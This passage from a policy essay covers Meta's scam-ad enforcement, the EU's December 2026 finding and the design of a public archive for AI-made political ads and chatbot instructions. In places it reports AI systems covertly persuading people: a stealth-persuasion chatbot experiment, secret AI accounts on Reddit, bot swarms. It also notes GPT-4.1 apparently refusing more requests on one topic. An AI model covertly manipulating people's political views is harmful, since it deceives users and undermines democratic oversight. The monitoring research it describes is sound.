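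The decline in user reports is more useful evidence because it comes from outside the library, but reports could also fall without any decline in fraud. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged users, according to a 2023 document, and people who expect to be ignored may stop reporting scams.

Nobody could have discovered the Japanese operation from the Ad Library, because its only visible effect there was that the results looked better. It became public because Reuters had seen internal documents.

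### The Commission's finding of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess the risk, even though the company named it in each of its first four annual risk reports. It thinks Meta insufficiently examined several tactics, including AI-made or manipulated ads in which public figures seem to have profited from an investment.

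The Commission also found that Meta had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, and had given users inadequate tools to report them. It suggested verifying advertisers, training human reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks.

Meta responded to the findings with "We flat out reject this", according to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026). Stone, speaking for Meta, noted that the findings were preliminary. He said Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user reported them. The remaining 8% would be nearly 13 million ads that Meta removed only after a report. The total does not show how many scam ads Meta missed or how long the removed ads had been running. A high total could reflect good enforcement or a large number of scams.

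The role of archive data is uncertain. The Commission lists its evidence as public external sources, Meta's internal responses and replies to the Commission's questions, and complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not mention the Ad Library. The figures on the scale of the problem could have come from Meta itself.

The library could plausibly have contributed to the Commission's finding indirectly. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) says the finding follows evidence the federation had shared. BEUC's Austrian and Czech members backed its complaint, so the complaint may be among those the regulators passed on. Some of its examples probably came from the library too, since Meta claimed that groups had sent a link to the library as a whole. But no published document traces a particular archive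 entry to the Commission's conclusion.

BEUC had also accused the platforms of breaking Article 39, the ad-archive rule. The December finding concerns risk assessment and protective measures, so it does not settle whether Meta handled library searches lawfully.

The case has reached the third step of the chain, more than two and a half years after the Commission opened it. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta estimated it earned from high-risk scam ads. The X decision suggests that a fine could be far below the maximum.

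Outsiders still find it hard to judge whether Meta's protective measures work. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published five weeks before the finding, concludes that the DSA has so far failed to make their effectiveness more transparent.

### Five kinds of response

Advertisers and platforms have responded to archives, and to the rules that came with them, in five main ways.

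| Response | Example | What a visitor to the archive may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Most US campaigns declared their political ads to Facebook | More ads with a named payer |
| Relabelling | US pages stopped declaring political ads after Facebook suspended them in 2020 | Fewer political ads |
| Moving to unrecorded channels | Some Hungarian campaigning moved to influencers | Fewer political ads |
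| Withdrawal | Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU | Few or no political ads |
| Managing the archive's appearance | Meta cleared popular searches in Japan | Fewer scam ads |

The categories describe what people did, but their motives are often less clear. As early as 2019, Edelson and colleagues found advertisers bypassing the archives "intentionally or accidentally", and an undeclared ad looks the same in both cases. Google's deletion of terminated ads makes its archive look better, whether or not anyone intended that. Few of the responses were reactions to an archive alone. The EU withdrawals also avoided rules on consent and targeting, and the US pages had a strong reason to stop declaring their ads because Facebook would have blocked declared ads.

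Meta responded differently in Taiwan and Japan. In Taiwan, its staff calculated that fines of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad would exceed the company's total profits there, and Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline. In Japan, it faced only the threat of a rule and cleaned up its ad library's search results. Two countries are too few to prove that the size of the penalty made the difference, but Meta gave this reason for its decision in Taiwan in its own documents. It also estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, so bad publicity from a library search would have to be very damaging to outweigh those losses.

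Publicity can lead a company to publish less. Horwitz used Meta's public directory of "Badged Partners" to find some of the agencies that agreed to run his test ads. After Reuters showed Meta that some of these partners openly offered to break its rules, the company deleted the directory and said it was reviewing the programme.

A falling count of ads in an archive does not, on its own, show that a policy has worked. Fewer scam ads in a search could mean that scammers have given up, changed their wording or moved to another country, or that the platform has learned which words people search for. Fewer political ads could mean that campaigns are spending less, or that they have stopped declaring their ads as political.

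## What an archive of AI persuasion should contain

Every record examined so far has lacked something that someone needed to judge a campaign.

| Record | What it held | What it lacked | Who found the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's library, 2020–21 | Declared political ads, payers, spending ranges | Undeclared ads that Meta had missed | University researchers who copied the library daily |
| X's EU archive | Links, funders, targeting criteria | 42% of a sample of ads | Paul Bouchaud, using ads from users' feeds |
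| Meta's library in Hungary | All ads, including removed ones | Dates of labels and removals | Think tanks and civil society groups |
| Google's EU political archive | Seven years of ads | The whole archive, after Google stopped selling political ads | Liz Carolan, who writes an Irish newsletter |
| Meta's and Google's US archives | Ads and payers | A field for AI use | New York University researchers |
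| US broadcast political files | Buyers, prices, refused requests | The ads themselves | Anyone who reads the rules |
| EU database of removals | Millions of decisions | The removed content | Academic auditors |
| AI developers' reports | Totals and selected cases | Prompts, error rates, most cases | Anyone who reads the reports |

Outsiders found nearly all of these gaps, and in most cases the company that kept the record had also decided what to leave out. But the gaps need different remedies. A missing column for AI is visible to anyone who opens the data file, and a law that lists the required columns can fix it. Missing ads leave no trace, so finding them takes a second collection of ads from another source. The loss of a whole archive is easy to notice, but nobody can restore it without a copy.

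### Existing proposals

The most detailed proposal is a technical standard that Laura Edelson and four colleagues published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2021. It covers all ads on any platform that runs ads without human review, lets advertisers target people by personal characteristics, or reaches more than a third of US adults. Every day, each platform would send a file of its ads to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would publish them in one database. As Liberties points out, including all ads avoids the need to agree on a definition of political advertising.

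The standard handles changes particularly well. A platform would mark a change as an "update" if the old information had once been true, and as "correct" if it had been wrong. If an entry turned out not to match a real ad, the platform would mark it as deleted without erasing it. A dated version for every change would have let the monitors in Hungary see when Meta labelled an ad political. However, the FTC would keep the full history for only two years. After that, it would have only the latest version of each entry, which it would keep for seven years.

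The storage estimate also looks too low for an archive of AI-made video. Edelson and her colleagues guessed that platforms would run 5 million new ads a day, taking up about 1 terabyte:

1 terabyte / 5 million ads = 200 kilobytes per ad

That is enough for some text and a picture, but a short video can easily take up 5 megabytes. If the average ad were that large, the archive would grow by 25 terabytes a day. Storing identical files only once would save some of this space.

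None of the standard's main groups of data covers how an advertiser made an ad. Paget proposed in 2024 that the Federal Election Commission, which oversees US campaign finance, keep a repository showing which political ads contain synthetic media. Paget acknowledges that the commission has authority only over ads about candidates in the 60 days before an election, and that an ad released on the last evening might enter the repository too late to inform anyone. Paget also acknowledges that a yes-or-no label would not distinguish a two-minute ad containing five seconds of a synthetic President Biden from an ad made entirely with AI.

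*Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, argues that chatbot replies are too individual for a public ad registry. Lin proposes that during regulated election periods, a chatbot's sponsor instead keep a written "instruction set", which election authorities could ask to see. It would cover what the chatbot may promote, which claims it must avoid and when it should refer a conversation to someone else. But a description written for a regulator may differ from the instructions the model receives, so an archive should hold the exact text and the model version. Lin would also exempt genuine academic research from some of the rules. That exemption would need conditions, since the secret accounts on Reddit belonged to university researchers.

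Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want outsiders to build their own record of what chatbots say. Nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered last month, so someone has to ask at the time. Their AI Watchman project puts the same questions about hundreds of topics to models every week. In August 2025, it picked up signs that GPT-4.1 had begun refusing more requests about Israel. Because answers vary by chance, they recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. For 300 topics, five models and 20 repetitions a week, a year of monitoring would require:

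300 × 5 × 20 × 52 = 1.56 million replies

At one cent per reply, that would cost $15,600 in one language. The cost rises quickly with more languages, longer conversations and different user profiles.

The results of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with covertly persuasive chatbots, support this kind of monitoring. The paper notes that hidden persuasion must appear in a chatbot's replies, where outsiders could detect it. To have a larger effect, a company's chatbot would need to bring up politics more often or argue more forcefully, which would presumably make the persuasion easier to notice. The paper also cites figures showing that about 5.75% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Monitors who tested only "Who should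 I vote for?" would therefore miss most of the opportunities to persuade.

For unpaid posts, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would pool evidence about coordinated AI-run accounts, let approved researchers analyse it and publish verified reports on serious incidents. It could cover campaigns that buy no ads, but only once someone had detected them.

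The advertising industry has its own reasons to want a common record. In *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), Divya Sridhar warns that campaigns can turn one approved ad into hundreds of versions, and that information about its sponsor and origin can get lost as files pass between agencies, AI companies and platforms. Sridhar recommends supplementing state laws with the industry's voluntary principles, which include provenance and durable records. Agreeing on a format may be difficult. Who Targets Me based a draft standard on a Google project for ad data, then found that it was incompatible with the data Google published on political ads.

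### What each entry should contain

An archive could combine these proposals. It should cover every paid ad on large platforms, along with the instructions and model version of any chatbot that a party, campaign or paid advocate uses to persuade the public. It should exclude private conversations and ordinary people's unpaid posts.

| Field | What the archive should hold | The failure it addresses |
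|---|---|---|
| Content | A copy of the text, pictures, sound and video | X's links stopped working when advertisers deleted posts |
| Payer | A verified name and a permanent number | Facebook accepted false payer names |
| AI use and tool | Declarations, marks in the file and detector results, in separate columns | Researchers had to look for AI-made ads by hand |
| Template and variants | A number shared by all ads from the same brief or prompt | Meta treated relaunched videos as new cases |
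| Targeting | The advertiser's choices, separate from the platform's | EU archives attributed both to the advertiser |
| Reach and spending | Exact totals for a group of variants, ranges for each one | Meta's highest spending range in Hungary had no upper limit |
| Classification history | The date of every label and change | Nobody knew when Meta had recognised an ad as political |
| Removal reason | The date, the rule and whether software decided | Google's removed ads disappeared from its archive |
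| Rejection totals | Attempts, refusals, repeats and a tested error rate | OpenAI's count of refusals had no total to compare it with |

An archive should carefully define the field that records AI use. As *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) explains, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but not if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could probably meet both conditions by having an employee approve each message. An archive that copied this exemption could miss most AI-written political text.

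Advertisers should declare whether they used AI for text, pictures, voices or video, and whether the ad shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Researchers could then count deepfakes without including every ad with an AI-written script. Declarations about text would be almost impossible to check.

Advertisers would also declare which ads come from the same template. A platform can confirm this if the ads were made with its own AI tools. Otherwise, it can run software that matches similar text and images, though this will sometimes group unrelated ads that share a slogan. The archive should therefore show whether each link comes from the advertiser's declaration or from the matching software.

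Not everyone needs access to everything.

| Who has access | Data |
|---|---|
| The public | Ads that ran, payers, AI use, targeting, group totals, history, removal reasons and rejection totals |
| Approved researchers | Harmful content from removed ads, samples of blocked ads and exact figures for single variants |
| Regulators | Identity documents, payment records and names withheld from the public |

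When a platform removes an ad only for breaking its own rules, the public should still see the ad and who paid for it. If the platform suspects a crime, the entry could replace the payer's name with the permanent number. Readers could then connect the ad to others from the same source without anyone being publicly accused of a crime. In the EU, both changes would require amending Article 39(3) of the DSA, which requires platforms to omit the content and payer of removed ads.

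Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is illegal to store. For these images, the 2021 standard would have platforms send a digital fingerprint, which software can match against known images without anyone seeing them.

### A campaign with 12,000 variants

Suppose a group called Fair Fares opposes a new transport tax. It writes three templates, about cost, safety and delays. A model produces ten wordings of each for 400 audiences, defined by district, age and gender:

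3 × 10 × 400 = 12,000 variants

Fair Fares discards 9,000 of them and submits the other 3,000 to a platform. The platform blocks 600 and shows 2,400.

| Variants | Number | What the archive holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 2,400 | All of them in full, grouped under three templates | The public |
| Blocked by the platform | 600 | A count by reason, and a random sample of 60 in full | The public sees the count; approved researchers see the sample |
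| Discarded by the campaign | 9,000 | A count only | The public |

Grouping lets people see how large the campaign was. Suppose each of the 2,400 ads costs $9 and appears 900 times, for a total of $21,600 and 2.16 million impressions. In Meta's library, each ad would fall into the lowest range, "under 1,000" impressions. Someone who added up the ranges would learn only that the campaign had somewhere between a few thousand and 2.4 million impressions. With an exact total for the group, a reporter who opened any one ad would see the scale of the whole campaign.

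Reviewers can use the 60 sampled ads to check whether the platform blocks the right ads. If they decide that six of them broke no rule, the best estimate is that the platform wrongly blocked 60 of the 600, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 100. That range is too wide to judge how the platform treated Fair Fares, but samples from many campaigns would give a useful error rate.

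The platform should also compare the ads it blocked with the 2,400 it showed. If 200 of those shown were nearly identical to blocked ads, the platform should publish that number, because it would suggest that Fair Fares had evaded the block by making small changes. If the platform later removes some of the 2,400, it should keep their entries in the archive, with the date and reason for removal.

The count of 9,000 discarded drafts is the least reliable number in the entry because the platform never received those drafts. If Fair Fares used a commercial model, the model's developer could check the count. Otherwise, the public would have to rely on the group's own report.

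If Fair Fares also runs a chatbot on its website, the archive should hold every version of the chatbot's instructions, the name of the model and the date of each change, but not users' conversations with it.

### Who should keep it

Platforms should supply the data but not control the only copy. Meta cleaned up the search results that Japanese regulators were likely to see, and Google withdrew seven years of European records. The 2021 standard would give the archive to the FTC, but it also allows for another public body or an independent institution to hold it.

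An archive run by a government carries a different risk. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus insists that the proposed observatory must not become a government-run "Ministry of Truth". This is less of a danger for an archive that doesn't decide which ads are true, but a government might still want to delete entries that embarrass it. In Hungary, the government and its allies were by far the largest political advertisers.

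A public institution independent of ministers, such as a national library, would be a better choice to run the archive. It would receive the platforms' files every day, and at least two universities would keep copies. The library would publish a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so anyone with a copy could prove that the official version had changed. It should keep the text and the history of each entry indefinitely, because Meta's seven-year limit has already erased the earliest part of its record. It could delete videos sooner if storing them becomes too expensive.

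The library would also host removed ads, as the 2021 standard suggests, so platforms would not have to keep displaying material they had banned. A fee based on advertising revenue could pay for this.

### Testing it from outside

A library can preserve only what the platforms send it, so an independent group should collect ads from volunteers' screens and search the library for them the next day, three months later and after a year. The sample must include ads from accounts that the platform has since suspended, because most of the ads lost on X came from such accounts.

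The test need not be very large. If an archive contains about 95% of ads, the number needed to measure that share to within two percentage points is:

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

Each ad should come from a different volunteer, and each platform and country would need its own sample. About 16,000 people installed the Ad Observer extension, so finding enough volunteers seems realistic in large countries, though perhaps not in small ones such as Malta.

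Volunteers can't see what an advertiser spent or whom it tried to exclude. Testers could check the archive's spending and exclusion fields by buying a few harmless ads and comparing their receipts and settings with its entries. They would have to use ordinary accounts, or the platform might take special care with their ads.

Testers should also run an automatic search every day. In October 2023, X's search tool failed for at least ten days. The European Commission says that Who Targets Me and the research company CheckFirst reported the fault, which came from a badly constructed download link that would have been easy to fix.

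Testers need legal protection because platforms have suspended researchers who collected their own data. Metaxa and Engler want legislators to create a "safe harbor" for people who audit AI models or study their users. The same protection should cover volunteers who share the ads they see.

### When a platform leaves

Before its EU ban took effect, Google told advertisers in *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) that past EU election ads would "remain publicly accessible" in its general archive, subject to retention policies. But on 28 September 2025, Carolan noticed that the archive no longer showed political ads from any EU country, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. Many of the ads were still there under other headings, so Google's notice was partly accurate.

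With daily transfers, the library would already have had these records, including their political labels. A platform that leaves a country should have to send any outstanding corrections first, and its departure should not shorten the time that the library keeps its ads.

A platform that bans political ads but still runs other ads should keep sending data on all its ads. Otherwise, it could end its reporting duty by announcing a ban that it does not enforce. The first outside test after a ban should look for political ads that the platform has failed to recognise.

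### Privacy

An archive of targeting data can reveal something about the people who saw an ad. Under the 2021 standard, if the published criteria describe fewer than 100 people, the platform must hide the most restrictive criterion. If a Fair Fares ad targeted women over 65 in a district with 80 of them, the public might see only that it targeted women in that district, with a note that one criterion was hidden.

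A minimum audience size of 100 protects people in a single entry, but a snooper can compare the many entries from a campaign with 2,400 ads. Suppose one ad reaches all 140 teachers in a town and another reaches only the 138 who don't have a particular illness. Both audiences exceed 100, but subtracting one from the other reveals that two teachers have the illness. Rounding the sizes of small audiences and hiding sensitive criteria would prevent most such calculations.

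Neither measure helps when the personal information is in the message. A model could write each person a separate ad that mentions their recent divorce or lost job. The archive could publish the template with those details blanked out and let approved researchers see a sample of the full ads. But if the details are what make the message manipulative, the public version will look harmless.

### Small speakers

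A resident who spends $50 on an ad about a school board may not want their name in a permanent archive. Smaller platforms could also struggle with the technical work. The 2021 standard would cover a small site that runs ads without human review. A US bill from the same year, described in Digiday's *Cheat Sheet*, applied only to services with more than 100 million monthly users. A high threshold makes more sense for an archive that requires daily files.

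For individuals, the archive could show a permanent number instead of a name until they had spent, say, $500 in a year. Larger campaigns would exploit this. Fair Fares could split its $21,600 among 44 supporters and keep each below the threshold. Identity checks would stop one person from opening 44 accounts, but they would not reveal that 44 real people were spending someone else's money. A lower threshold would make splitting harder but would expose more of the people the numbers were supposed to protect.

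Digiday also warns that access to ad data could expose campaigns' strategies. A well-funded opponent could use AI to copy a small campaign's best idea within hours. The 2021 standard concedes that transparency affects competitors unequally, but argues that markets generally work better with more information. That argument is weaker in an election, where voters gain little when one side can quickly copy the other. Publishing targeting details a few days late would help small campaigns, but journalists would not have those details in the last days before a vote, when they need them most.

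### A training set for manipulators

Someone could download the archive and train a model on it to write more persuasive ads. It would be less useful for this than transcripts from persuasion experiments, but it does show how long each ad ran. Campaigns usually stop paying for ads that don't work, so the ads that ran longest were probably among the most effective.

This is a reason to publish exact figures for groups of variants but only ranges for individual ads, which would make it harder for a manipulator to tell which of the ten wordings about safety Fair Fares had favoured. The dates would still reveal some of this, but without them researchers couldn't study when an ad ran or how quickly the platform acted. The archive would therefore help manipulators a little, though they can already study the existing libraries.

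### Models that report to nobody

Lin points out that freely available models can also be highly effective at producing persuasive claims, and that any organisation can run them cheaply. No developer would count these models' refusals or confirm which tool made an ad.

An archive can still capture paid ads written with a local model, because a platform must accept and show any ad before people see it. If Fair Fares used a local model, the archive would lose any independent check on the 9,000 drafts and perhaps the name of the tool, but it would still contain the 2,400 ads that people saw and record that the platform blocked 600.

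The archive would do little about AI-run accounts that post for free. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination and promptly disclose which accounts they have flagged. They also expect operators to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements. Better detection could then lead platforms to flag more genuine activists by mistake. An observatory should record flagged accounts separately and let people appeal before it publishes their account names.

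### Rules on conduct

A sceptic could agree that an archive should contain all of these fields and still think that legislators should prioritise other measures, such as verifying advertisers, banning deceptive deepfakes of candidates or, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest, disrupting the businesses that sell fake engagement and influence operations. For scams, the evidence for verification is stronger, because it reduced scam ads in Meta's own tests and nobody has measured a similar effect from an archive. A government that could adopt only one measure against scams should choose verification.

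Political persuasion is harder to regulate this way because a verified advertiser can still mislead voters, and broad bans can prevent useful speech. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters* criticises Brazil's electoral court for banning all voting advice from chatbots. Chatbots can engage voters at their own level of knowledge and interest. The article recommends that platforms, including chatbots, tell users when and how someone has targeted a political ad at them.

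Checking whether anyone obeys rules on conduct also requires records. Meta's ban on political ads in the EU would have been much harder to check if its library had contained only ads that advertisers declared as political. Anyone monitoring Brazil's ban would need to question chatbots repeatedly and keep the answers.

But records are of limited use if nobody enforces the rules, as Hungary's election showed. A law that creates an archive should also specify who must investigate a documented violation, how quickly they must respond and what penalty they can impose.
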